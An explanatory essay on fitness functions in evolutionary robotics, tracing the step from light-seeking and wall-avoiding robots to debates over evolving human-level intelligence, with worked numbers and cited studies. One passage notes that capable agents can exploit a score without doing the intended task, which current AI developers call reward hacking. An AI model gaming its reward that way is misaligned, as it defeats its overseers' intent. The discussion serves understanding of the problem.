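# Fitness functions for evolving complex behaviour: from insect-level tasks to human-level intelligence

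## Evolutionary algorithms, fitness functions and the question

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by keeping a population of candidates, scoring each one, copying the better ones with small random changes, and repeating the cycle many times. The rule that produces the score is called the fitness function. When the candidates are controllers for robots or simulated animals, the fitness function has to define good behaviour in a form a computer can calculate. A line or two of code is enough to score walking or driving up to a lamp. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether anyone could write such a rule for far more complex behaviour, up to human-level intelligence, and about what might replace it if nobody can.

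### One generation of a light-seeking robot

Suppose an engineer wants a small two-wheeled robot to approach a lamp. The robot has a light sensor on each side and a motor on each wheel. An artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, links the sensors to the motors. A string of bits, the genotype, records the strength of each connection. *Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux et al., 2015) describes the field's standard cycle, which would run as follows for this robot, with invented numbers.

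The computer generates forty random genotypes. For each one, it builds the encoded network, places the robot two metres from the lamp, lets it run for thirty seconds and records where it ends up. Fitness is the number of metres by which the robot has closed the distance, or zero if it has ended no nearer. Most of this first generation is useless. One robot spins on the spot and scores 0. Another drives straight ahead, happens to be pointing roughly the right way, and scores 0.5. A third happens to have a weak connection from the left sensor to the right wheel and another from the right sensor to the left wheel. Light on the left speeds up its right wheel, so it turns left, towards the lamp, and scores 1.5.

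Next comes selection. A common method gives each robot a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to its score:

p(i) = f(i) / [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(40)]

Here f(i) is the fitness of robot i and p(i) is its chance of being chosen for any one parent slot. If the forty fitness scores add up to 20 and there are forty slots, the light-follower will fill 40 × 1.5 / 20 = 3 slots on average. The lucky driver will fill one on average, and the spinner will fill none.

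The parents then reproduce. In the genetic algorithm, the best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm, this typically takes two operations. *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (Channon and Damper, 2000) describes both. Crossover cuts two parents' strings at the same random points and assembles a child from matching pieces. Mutation randomly alters a small proportion of the child's string. Many of these changes do harm or make no difference, but occasionally one strengthens the crossed connections, so the child reaches the lamp sooner and takes a larger share of the places in the next round. The cycle stops when a robot is good enough or the computer has run all the trials it is allowed.

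The engineer never specified how the robot should turn. A one-line fitness function that scored distance from the lamp was enough, because selection kept copying errors in the wiring that happened to improve the score. But a robot that rams the lamp scores as well as one that stops beside it, so selection does not favour stopping.

### Artificial and natural selection

The engineer's lamp score is a case of artificial selection, because someone outside the system wrote the rule for what reproduces. A simulation can also use natural selection, with no written score. Its organisms move, feed, fight and copy themselves, and those that survive and copy themselves become more common. Channon and Damper take this distinction from Norman Packard, who in 1989 separated "extrinsic adaptation", governed by a specified fitness function, from "intrinsic adaptation", which happens automatically as many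 evolving subsystems interact. Adaptation in Channon and Damper's simulated world, Geb, is intrinsic.

Fitness means different things under artificial and natural selection. Under artificial selection, it is a number the computer calculates before any individual reproduces, whereas under natural selection it describes success after the event, which Doncieux and colleagues note can be assessed only by counting offspring. The two kinds of selection can also favour opposite behaviours. In their example, a team of patrolling robots would cover the most ground by keeping apart, but if the robots can reproduce only when they meet, those that keep apart are less likely to leave descendants.

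Many systems mix the two. Channon and Damper discuss a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman, in which simple programs moved about a grid with food in two farm areas. Each program's "strength" rose when it ate and fell at every time step. It reproduced above one threshold and died below another. The farms had opposite seasons, and each yielded less after the programs had overgrazed or neglected it. Some programs became farmers that stayed in place, while others became nomads that circled the world and passed through each farm in its summer. When the experimenters separated them, the farmers survived but the nomads did not, because they needed the farmers to tend the farms between visits. The experimenters had written the strength rule, but they had not included migration in it.

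From cases like this, Channon and Damper conclude that artificial selection "can only select for that which is specified", so anything really new must come from the interactions. This depends partly on what they count as new. They use the term "evolutionary emergence" for new kinds of structure and behaviour that force an observer to revise the description of the system. The light-seeking robot's crossed wiring was not specified either, but they would not count it as evolutionary emergence. Their argument allows artificial selection to find unexpected ways to reach a specified goal, but it raises a difficulty when nobody knows how to specify the goal.

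### What "insect-level" and "human-level" mean

In this literature, insect-level behaviour means short, sensor-driven skills such as walking, avoiding obstacles and approaching light. Real insects can do much more than this, including things far beyond any light-seeking robot. *Arthropod spatial cognition* (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020) describes how honeybees navigate over several kilometres, learn abstract properties of flowers such as symmetry, and tell their nest mates where food is. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports that bumblebees could learn to open a two-step puzzle box from trained demonstrator bees.

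Human-level intelligence means matching or exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) define it in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They add that a machine is unlikely to match people exactly in every domain, since software already outperforms us in many of them.

Neuron counts give a rough idea of the distance between insects and humans. The usual figure for a fruit fly is 100,000. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped a whole fly brain and found 139,255, while Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, used a different method and found about 199,000. A worker honeybee has about 810,000 according to Pfeffer and Wolf, or 960,000 according to *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries*. The usual figure for a human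 is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four male brains, compared it with a later study of five female brains, and concluded that the data support no range narrower than about 61 to 99 billion. On any of these figures, a human brain has roughly as many neurons as 100,000 bees.

Neuron counts do not measure behaviour. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum and suggests that this may reflect specialised sensing and movement. Pfeffer and Wolf describe wasps with brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer that still fly, mate and search for hosts. A cockroach has more neurons than a worker honeybee. Neuron counts depend partly on body size, because a bigger body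 has more skin and muscle and needs more nerve cells to serve them.

### The Sussex proposal of 1992

The case for evolving robot controllers began with the difficulty of designing them. When Harvey, Husbands and Cliff wrote *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992) at the University of Sussex, the most promising approach to robot control came from Rodney Brooks at MIT. Brooks built simple behaviours first, each wired all the way from sensor to motor, and then added more complex ones in layers that could suppress or inhibit the layers below. The Sussex group thought this approach would soon reach its limit, because a designer who adds a layer has to foresee how it will affect all the others and how all of them will respond to the world. Complexity can therefore grow with the number of possible interactions between modules, which rises much faster than the number of modules. Five modules have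 10 possible pairwise interactions, and 20 modules have 190. If any group of modules may interact, 20 of them allow about a million combinations.

Harvey and colleagues concluded that a designer of robot controllers faced either a planning problem too large to compute or a creative leap that nobody could turn into a method. They proposed evolving the controllers instead. The experimenter might not be able to understand an evolved network, but would only need to judge how well the robot behaved. They argued that controllers should start small and grow gradually, so that each increase in complexity built on something that already worked.

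Their first experiments, in simulation, show that simple behaviour can evolve from a score that specifies very little. They modelled a real cylindrical robot with whiskers and bumpers in an office-like space with walls, pillars and doorways, and evolved populations of 40 networks for 50 generations. In one experiment, fitness was the distance the robot got from its starting point in a fixed time. Early robots sat still or ran into things. Later ones drove straight at full speed in open space and turned at obstacles, although the score included no term for avoiding them.

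A harder task scored each robot on the area its path enclosed. Random noise and random starting places made a robot's results vary between trials, so the group had to combine several results into one score, and how they did this strongly affected which robots evolved. When they used the average, the robots did better on average, but their worst runs were very poor. When they used the worst run, the gap between worst and average narrowed and the robots became far more reliable.

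Harvey and colleagues state at the start of their proposal that evolution can replace design if "some objective fitness function can be derived" for any candidate controller, and all of this depends on that condition. They offered natural evolution as the existence proof for the approach, though tasks as simple as wandering round an office did not need one. But nature, as Channon and Damper point out, has no explicit evaluation function. Natural evolution proves that selection can produce very complex behaviour, but not that a person can write a fitness function that will do the same.

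### Three claims

The doubts that followed amount to three claims, which are separable, and a person could accept any one without the others.

*Fitness becomes harder to specify as behaviour becomes more complex.* A few years later, Cliff himself tried with Zaera and Bruten to evolve simulated fish that would swim in schools, and failed. Channon and Damper quote the three researchers' conclusion that writing an effective fitness function can be at least as hard as building the controller by hand. If that holds generally, the Sussex proposal gives the designer a different problem but not an easier one. The failure doesn't clearly support this conclusion, though, because the explanation they found most convincing was that their simulated world was too simple for schooling to arise. Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful about written fitness functions. They suggest that engineers could set evolving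 programs a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests, and so avoid much of the waste in natural selection. They did not build such a series, and whether anyone can is disputed.

*Social interaction or human judges may be needed to supply the selection.* People recognise a good conversation or a natural-looking walk without being able to state the rule they apply. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that the experimenter's judgement could stand in for natural selection. Other members of a group might also supply selection unintentionally, if success in the group requires ever better prediction of what the others will do. The claim could mean that judges or companions are a convenient source of selection where a written score is clumsy, or that they are the only source that works. It is much easier to find evidence that they are convenient than to show that they are necessary.

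In competitive co-evolution, each agent's score depends on opponents that are also evolving. The test gets harder as the opponents improve, so it can remain useful after every agent would have passed a fixed test. The experimenter only has to write the rules of the contest. Craig Reynolds, for example, first evolved animals to escape a predator that he had programmed by hand. He later let evolving agents play tag against each other, so he no longer had to design the opponent. Channon and Damper interpret the popularity of such methods as a response to people's trouble with fixed scores. Experiments are needed to determine whether a contest keeps producing new skills, stabilises or cycles through the same strategies.

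### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory can establish that a given kind of score must fail, or how quickly the search effort grows, if its assumptions about the task are true. Experiments are needed to test those assumptions. Useful experiments change one thing, such as the scoring rule, and repeat the run many times, because evolution depends heavily on chance. Doncieux and colleagues warn that a result obtained once shows only that "it is possible to obtain this result". They also describe the choice of tasks and fitness functions in evolutionary robotics as largely ad hoc, with few shared benchmarks. This makes it hard to compare published results to see how difficulty rises with task complexity.

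Sometimes the question is only whether a behaviour can evolve without an explicit fitness function. If creatures in a simulated world acquire the behaviour without one, that is enough to show that it can. A simulation in which evolution stalls is much harder to interpret, because the cause may be the missing fitness function, the physics, the genetic code or the size of the computer.

Biology offers the only known case in which selection has produced human-level intelligence. John Maynard Smith, the evolutionary theorist, complained that biologists had "been able to study only one evolving system". Shulman and Bostrom point out that any species able to ask how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a great many. We can therefore infer little from our own existence about how hard the process is. Comparisons between animal lineages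 that became clever independently provide better evidence, although researchers have to separate the effects of social life from those of diet, body size and many other factors.

Large AI systems provide a different kind of evidence for the argument, because their developers mostly train them rather than evolve them. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a numerical reward takes the place of fitness. Doncieux and colleagues point out that many such methods also learn from the individual steps of each trial, whereas evolution uses only the total. A trained system that reaches some ability therefore shows that people could write a workable score for it, but not that random variation and selection would have produced the ability with the same score.

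## Theory: why fitness is harder to specify for complex behaviour

Zaera, Cliff and Bruten blamed their trouble with the simulated fish partly on the lack of a formula for schooling. Other projects can fail even with the right formula. Every agent in the first generation may score zero, so selection has no differences to act on, or scores may rise steadily while the agents get further from the solution. These failures have different causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for another, though people tend to describe them all as a fitness function that is hard to write. There are at least five causes: difficulty knowing what to measure, exploits, the bootstrap problem, deception and the amount of testing needed for a fair score.

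The remedies roboticists have tried divide in a similar way. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review by Doncieux and Mouret, separates "goal refiners", which change the definition of a good solution, from "process helpers", which help the search to find one. A better definition of schooling won't help if none of the first fish can swim. When the definition itself rewards the wrong behaviour, improving the search won't correct it and may only produce that behaviour sooner.

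### What to measure, and what the score leaves out

The designer of a light-seeking robot can score it by its distance from the light. Schooling in fish has no single obvious measure, because the fish stay close together, avoid collisions and turn at about the same time. A score that rewards only closeness would rate a motionless pile of fish highly. If the score also penalises collisions, the designer has to decide how much closeness one collision is worth. A score that adds up ten such terms needs nine relative weights, and if the value of one term depends on another, the designer also has 45 pairs of terms to consider. A good conversation is harder still to score, because nobody has a convincing list of terms to include.

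An exploit is a way of scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. Exploits can occur even when the designer knows exactly what to aim for, as with the robot that rams its lamp. Complex behaviour makes them more likely, partly because the designer takes more for granted and so leaves more out of the score. More capable agents can also exploit the score in ways that simpler agents could not, so a score that worked for weak agents may stop working as they improve. Developers of current AI systems face the same problem, which they call reward hacking.

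### The bootstrap problem in numbers

The bootstrap problem occurs when every first-generation agent scores zero, so selection cannot start. Suppose a task has k steps, the score is 1 for completing all of them and 0 otherwise, and a random controller has an independent 0.1 chance of managing each step. The controller then completes the task with probability 0.1^k. A run with 100 agents per generation, 1,000 generations and one trial per agent makes 100,000 attempts.

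| Steps in the task | Chance that a random controller succeeds | Expected successes in 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001 |

With two steps, the first generation will probably contain a success and selection can begin at once, but with eight steps the experimenter would have to repeat the whole run about a thousand times to expect a single success. Until an agent succeeds, every score is zero, so the usual selection rule, which divides each agent's score by the total, divides zero by zero. The computer can then only pick parents at random, and the thousandth generation is no better than the first.

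A score that gives one point for each completed step lets selection favour partial success. Among 100 random controllers, about ten will complete the first step, and one of those will also complete the second. In the ideal case, each new attempt keeps the steps already gained and has a 0.1 chance of adding the next. Each step then takes ten attempts on average, so all eight take 80, compared with 100 million for the all-or-nothing score. Real evolution is slower because mutations often break what already works, but each extra step now adds to the effort instead of multiplying it.

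The designer must know the steps to award these points. A designer who rewards a robot for approaching a key, picking it up and carrying it to a door must already know that the door needs a key. Nobody can list such steps for human-level intelligence. Some steps may also be useless on their own. A reader's comment on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a 2020 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives language as an example. Speakers have to put rich meaning into sounds and listeners have to try to recover it, and neither skill is much use without the other.

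### Deception

A score is deceptive if steady improvement in it leads away from the solution. Suppose a robot is scored on how close it is to a lamp, and it starts inside a U-shaped wall with the lamp just beyond the closed end. It can reach the lamp by backing out and driving round, but this first takes it further away. In the early generations, robots that press against the closed end score best, while those that back out and get halfway round score worse and leave fewer copies. Unlike in the bootstrap problem, selection is working, but against the solution, and extra points for getting closer would make this worse.

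Complex behaviour probably makes deception more common, because more parts have to change together and the agent may perform worse while only some of them have changed. How much more common depends on the task, and no general formula covers it. Channon and Damper report a result by Kauffman and Levin for an extreme case, in which similar genotypes have completely unrelated scores. Finding an improvement then doesn't help locate the next one, and each improvement halves the expected number of better neighbours. Each therefore takes twice as long to find as the one before, so the twentieth takes about 500,000 times as long as the first.

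Most useful problems are easier than this, but how much easier depends on the genetic encoding as well as the fitness function. Channon and Damper point out that changing one bit in a working computer program will almost certainly ruin it, whereas a small change to a neural network tends to make it only a little better or worse. The same fitness function can therefore work with one encoding and fail with another, so a stalled run doesn't necessarily mean the fitness function was wrong. Novelty search, which rewards agents for behaving differently from earlier ones, is one response to deception.

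### The cost of a fair test

A fair test has to separate skill from luck and last long enough for skill to show. Legg and Hutter (2007) give an example of each requirement in *Universal Intelligence*.

In the first example, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets a note only by answering yes, and any intelligent player will have learned to say yes by the thirteenth. But unknown to the player, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Selection based on this one game would favour the dim player, and only a large number of different games would correct the mistake.

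The second example compares two learners. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2 points a round, and then earns 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds the quick learner is ahead by 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 it is behind by 900 to 936. Their totals are equal after 640 rounds, so any shorter test selects the learner that will do worse in the long run.

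Evaluation takes much more time and computation as the behaviour becomes more complex. At thirty seconds per trial, 100,000 trials of the light-seeking robot take about 35 days of simulated time. If the skill takes a year to learn and show, the same number of trials takes 100,000 years. A broad skill also needs testing in many conditions, and ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Shulman and Bostrom note that evaluating the candidates typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. They add that evaluating intelligence would plausibly mean simulating brain development, learning and thought in every candidate.

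### Does selection find only what someone specified?

Channon and Damper go beyond these practical difficulties and claim that only interactions can produce really new behaviour. They think a written score lacks feedback, because it stays the same however the agents evolve. When two species share resources and one improves enough, the other must improve too or die out, so what counts as fit changes as evolution proceeds.

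Channon and Damper anticipate the objection that artificial selection often surprises the experimenter. When an evolved solution uses only a fraction of the genotype that the experimenter thought necessary, they reply that an observer needs no new concepts to describe it. When the solution depends on a property of the robot that nobody had noticed, they attribute the novelty to the observer's ignorance. But if every surprise under a written score is either nothing new or something the observer could have known, their conclusion follows largely from how they define emergence.

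The score for a game of Go is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It does not separately reward sacrificing stones or building a position that will matter fifty moves later, yet a player needs these skills to beat strong opponents. Selection for winning can therefore favour complex methods that are not part of the score. Artificial selection can select only for what someone specified, but a person can specify a result without specifying, or even knowing, how to achieve it.

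Channon and Damper could reply that the complexity comes from the opponent, and they would be partly right. Suppose one beginner would win 1 game in 10,000 against a master, and a slightly better beginner would win 2. If each plays the master 100 times, there is a 97% chance that both lose every game and get the same score. Almost any competent player beats an opponent who plays at random every time, so those scores are the same too. A win or a loss is informative only when the opponent is close to the player's level, so an improving population needs increasingly strong opponents. Co-evolution can supply them, but a designer could also collect a set of fixed opponents of increasing skill.

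Leaving descendants is an even simpler criterion, and it produced both human beings and bacteria. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes alive today, compared with fewer than 10^10 people. Intelligence helps an animal leave descendants only in some circumstances. It uses energy and can delay maturity, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. The criterion was the same for every lineage, so the difference between bacteria and people came from their ancestors' traits and the conditions in which those ancestors lived.

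So the strong form of the argument fails, because a fitness function that is short to state can favour very complex behaviour. A weaker form still holds, which is that the function must separate better agents from worse ones at every level of skill, from the first generation to the last, and the agents must live in a world where the skill makes a difference. Scoring beginners on their games against a Go master fails the first condition, because beginners of different skill would all lose. Go fails the second if the goal is human-level intelligence, because a player can master the game without being able to do anything else.

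### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure is the most direct challenge to the idea that nobody can write a score for general intelligence. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It takes everything that it has observed, done and earned so far and chooses its next action, possibly at random.
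- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The reward defines the goal, so a game of chess and a maze are both environments.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward. They may involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
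- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment carries. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Σ means adding up the weighted rewards, and Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is preferable. They point out that intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the next.

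The measure ranks some agents in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little elsewhere, so its total is low. Legg and Hutter place it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has brought the best reward. Extending the table to cover the last two rounds raises the score further, because the agent can then learn patterns such as alternating between two actions. At least among simple agents, the formula can rank slightly better ones above slightly worse ones without anyone having to list the skills involved.

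No computer can calculate the score exactly. To find K(μ), it would have to check whether any shorter program also describes the environment. Some programs take a very long time to produce an answer and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which are which. A computer can find a short description but can't, in general, confirm that it is the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can keep improving its estimate without ever finishing. The paper offers an approximation for use as a practical test.

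The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter show that changing it changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small, but even a ten-bit change can multiply or divide a weight by about a thousand.

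An environment that takes 100 bits more to describe than another gets about 10^30 times less weight in the score. If human-level skills made a difference only in environments with long descriptions, they would barely change the score, and evolution could hardly select for them. Legg and Hutter's distinction between complexity and difficulty makes this less worrying. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so an environment with a short description, such as Go, can be very difficult. But nobody knows whether enough simple but difficult environments exist to lead a population from trivial pattern-matching to human-level intelligence.

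### A smooth series of tests

A designer could avoid the infinite sum by using a finite series of tests that get gradually harder, as Shulman and Bostrom propose. The universal intelligence measure gives the simplest environments the most weight, so the tests could start with those. Agents would move on to harder tests as they improved, but would keep taking the earlier ones so that they did not lose those skills.

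Such a series would deal with the bootstrap problem, because some agents would always be able to pass some of the tests. Deception is harder to avoid, because an agent might pass the first twenty tests with twenty separate tricks and be a poor starting point for the twenty-first. The proposal's success depends on whether the easiest way to pass the next test is usually to develop a more general ability or to add another trick.

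Ngo's post addresses this question, although it considers neural networks trained by small corrections to their errors rather than evolution. Under what he calls the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would lead a learning system fairly directly to general intelligence. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among large collections of separate tasks, and most systems will get stuck with narrow skills. Ngo distinguishes how much better a general agent would perform from how easily training could reach one, so an environment might reward a general agent more than any other and still produce only specialists.

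Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. Researchers once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but the systems built for chess, Go and StarCraft had skills useful only in those games. He also imagines giving another species a brain with as many neurons as ours, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting only its brain evolve for a hundred million years. He expects that most species would gain some useful new skills but would not reach advanced mathematics, perhaps because they live alone or cannot handle complex tools. Nobody can run this experiment, so his guess about the result is more an explanation of his view than evidence for it.

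One commenter objected that environments were not holding the field back. A lack of good simulators had not stopped anyone from solving Go, and researchers still had plenty of Atari games on which their systems did badly. Ngo agreed that the claim was weaker for the present and said he was mainly concerned with the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times more computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

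GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a more serious challenge. It was trained to predict text, an objective about as short to state as winning at Go, and it acquired a wide range of abilities. Ngo accepted this as a reason to think the environment mattered less than he had supposed, though he doubted that text alone would teach a system to reason. However, human writing is an unusually rich environment that no designer had to build. A system trained on it also avoids the problem of speakers and listeners, because the language already exists.

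Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* addresses a later, narrower version of the question, after some people had come to expect that better reinforcement learning environments would speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend. The post mostly rejects that argument but notes that the trend is already fast. Extrapolating from it, the post projects that within three years AI systems will complete half of the tasks that take a professional a month. This projection covers only self-contained, easily verified tasks, which are also the easiest to write a score for.

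### The cost of replaying evolution

If nobody can write a good enough fitness function, an engineer might try to copy natural evolution, which is known to have worked. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to replay the evolution of nervous systems within one year.

They began with about 10^19 insects alive at any time and gave each one a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. The total is 10^24 neurons, which they raised to 10^25 to allow for other animals. They assumed a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, so a one-year simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life. The remaining factor is the cost of simulating a neuron, in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS:

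computing power = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOPS per neuron

A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS, and an electrically realistic one needs 1.2 million. More detailed models could need up to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, and models that treat groups of neurons together could need up to 1,000 times less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. Their inputs produce the upper figure, but the lower figure should be about 10^34, which is 1,000 times the published number.

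On either figure, the replay needed far more computing power than was available. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10^15, enough to reach only the bottom of the published range.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that a better-aimed fitness function could allow intelligence to evolve with much less computation. Natural selection did not specifically favour intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and avoid much of this waste. They could not say how much computation this would save, but suggested that it might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Taking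 25 orders of magnitude off the bottom of their range leaves 10^6 FLOPS, which any mobile phone can exceed. Taking 5 off the top leaves 10^39, which is beyond any computer in prospect. This range is too wide for an engineer to judge whether evolving intelligence is feasible. The saving also depends on having a fitness function that measures intelligence well, and whether one can be specified is in dispute.

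The estimate covers only the computation needed to simulate neurons, not bodies and their surroundings, which evolution did not have to simulate. If intelligence could evolve only in a physically realistic world, far more computation would be needed, and a simulation accurate down to the smallest particles would be impossible. Robots in the real world would not need a simulated environment, but they might take millions of years to repeat the important steps. Shulman and Bostrom think a simplified environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They also think a good test might need far less computation than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life.

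A replay of evolution might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with enough computing power. Later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, have used the computation done by evolution as an upper limit on what human-level AI would require. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman explains that this limit is less secure than it seems, because our existence does not rule out that Earth needed several lucky steps. He infers from the roughly 1.1 billion years for which Earth will remain habitable that there were probably no more than seven such steps, with at most one since the first primates. This inference assumes that we should reason as if Earth were chosen at random from the planets with civilisations. If even one of the steps had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on a planet like ours, an engineer would have to replay evolution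 about a thousand times, on average, to produce human-level intelligence.

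## Robots and simulated animals evolved for hand-written tasks

Walking was one of the first behaviours that researchers evolved with a hand-written score. In 1992, Randall Beer and John Gallagher evolved neural networks to control the legs of a simulated six-legged insect. They scored each network by how far the insect moved forwards in a fixed time, and let the stepping order evolve. An insect that lurched a little way forwards outscored one that stood still, so selection could favour better networks long before any insect could walk properly.

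Most groups evolved their controllers in simulation, where hardware doesn't wear out and the programmer sets how unreliable the sensors are. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole evolutionary process on a real robot. Their experiment became a standard example of a hand-written fitness function, and it shows how much of a behaviour the designer can specify in a short formula.

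### A formula for avoiding walls

The robot, a Khepera, is 55 millimetres across and weighs 70 grams. It has two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, six at the front and two at the back. Floreano and Mondada put it in a looped corridor between 8 and 12 centimetres wide. Eighty neural networks each controlled it for 24 seconds in turn. Between turns, the computer spun the wheels at random for five seconds so that the place where one network stopped would not give the next an advantage. A generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took 65 hours.

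At every step, the computer calculated a score from the robot's own wheels and sensors:

fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

- V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn. This factor prevents the robot from sitting still.
- Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, with forwards counted as positive and backwards as negative. This factor prevents spinning. A robot that spins on the spot at full speed has the highest possible V, but its Δv is 1, so it scores nothing.
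- i is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active. This factor prevents the robot from hugging a wall, or from pushing against one with its wheels turning.

All three quantities range from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a robot cannot make up for a zero in one by doing well in the others.

Suppose one robot drives down the corridor at 60% of its top speed, with its wheels nearly matched (Δv = 0.04) and the walls at a moderate distance (i = 0.3). It scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.34. Another drives at 90% of its top speed but weaves (Δv = 0.25) and passes close to the walls (i = 0.5). It scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.23, so selection favours the slower robot.

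In the first generations, most of the robots spun on the spot. The best ones crept forwards in a straight line at about 2 millimetres per second, though the Khepera could reach 80. A robot that slow can score no more than 0.025, but this was above zero, so selection could favour it. By about the fiftieth generation, the best robots drove smooth laps of the corridor without touching the walls.

The robots also evolved two habits that the formula did not directly reward. The Khepera is round and drives equally well in both directions, but in every run the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Those that went the other way got stuck in corners and soon died out. The best robots also never went faster than 48 millimetres per second, even when Floreano and Mondada continued evolution to generation 200. The network read its sensors only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed,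 the robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between readings, and it had only 25 millimetres to spare in the narrowest part of the corridor.

The evolved robots also did better than a simple hand-designed controller, which slowed to a halt when it met an obstacle head-on because equal readings on both sides cancelled out. The evolved networks also responded to what the motors had just been doing, which let the robots escape. Still, "fast, straight and away from walls" almost fully describes the behaviour the experimenters wanted, so evolution only had to find a network that produced it.

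### A charger that the score left out

Two years later, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada made much the same criticism of their own formula. They wrote that a robot evolved with such a detailed score could hardly be called autonomous, because the experimenter had dictated its behaviour. They wanted to see whether a more complex behaviour would evolve with a simpler score and richer surroundings.

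They moved the Khepera to a small square arena, put a tower of lamps in one corner and painted the floor beneath it black. The robot now had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. Crossing the black patch refilled the battery at once, and no robot could live for more than 150 steps. A real battery would have stretched the experiment from ten days to about six years. The new score was

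fitness = V × (1 − i)

added up over the robot's life and divided by 150. The robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch. Without the straightness factor, a robot could do reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the arena.

After 240 generations, the best robot crossed the arena at nearly full speed and returned to the charger when its battery was about 10% full, about five steps before the robot would have stopped. It turned round and left immediately. When Floreano and Mondada placed it at four points equally far from the charger, it avoided the black patch if its battery was full and drove straight there if the battery was nearly empty. When they switched off the lamps, it ended its run circling in the middle of the arena, which they interpreted as a search for the light.

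The score had no term for the charger, but the experiment still rewarded using it, because a robot that never recharged stopped after 50 steps and could earn at most a third of the maximum score. The experimenters had written the rules for the battery and the time limit, and had marked the charger with a lamp. They had moved part of their design from the fitness function into the environment. This is often a good exchange, because a designer can build a battery and a charger without knowing how a robot should plan its return.

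Floreano and Mondada repeated the result from different starting networks, but when they put small obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly. When they added the obstacles only after the robots could find the charger, the best robots still reached it from very few starting places after almost 1,000 hours. Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* reports that populations of charger-seeking robots adapted very quickly to other important changes in their surroundings. But Floreano and Mondada thought the trouble with obstacles raised a serious question about harsher environments, and they suggested letting each robot learn during its life.

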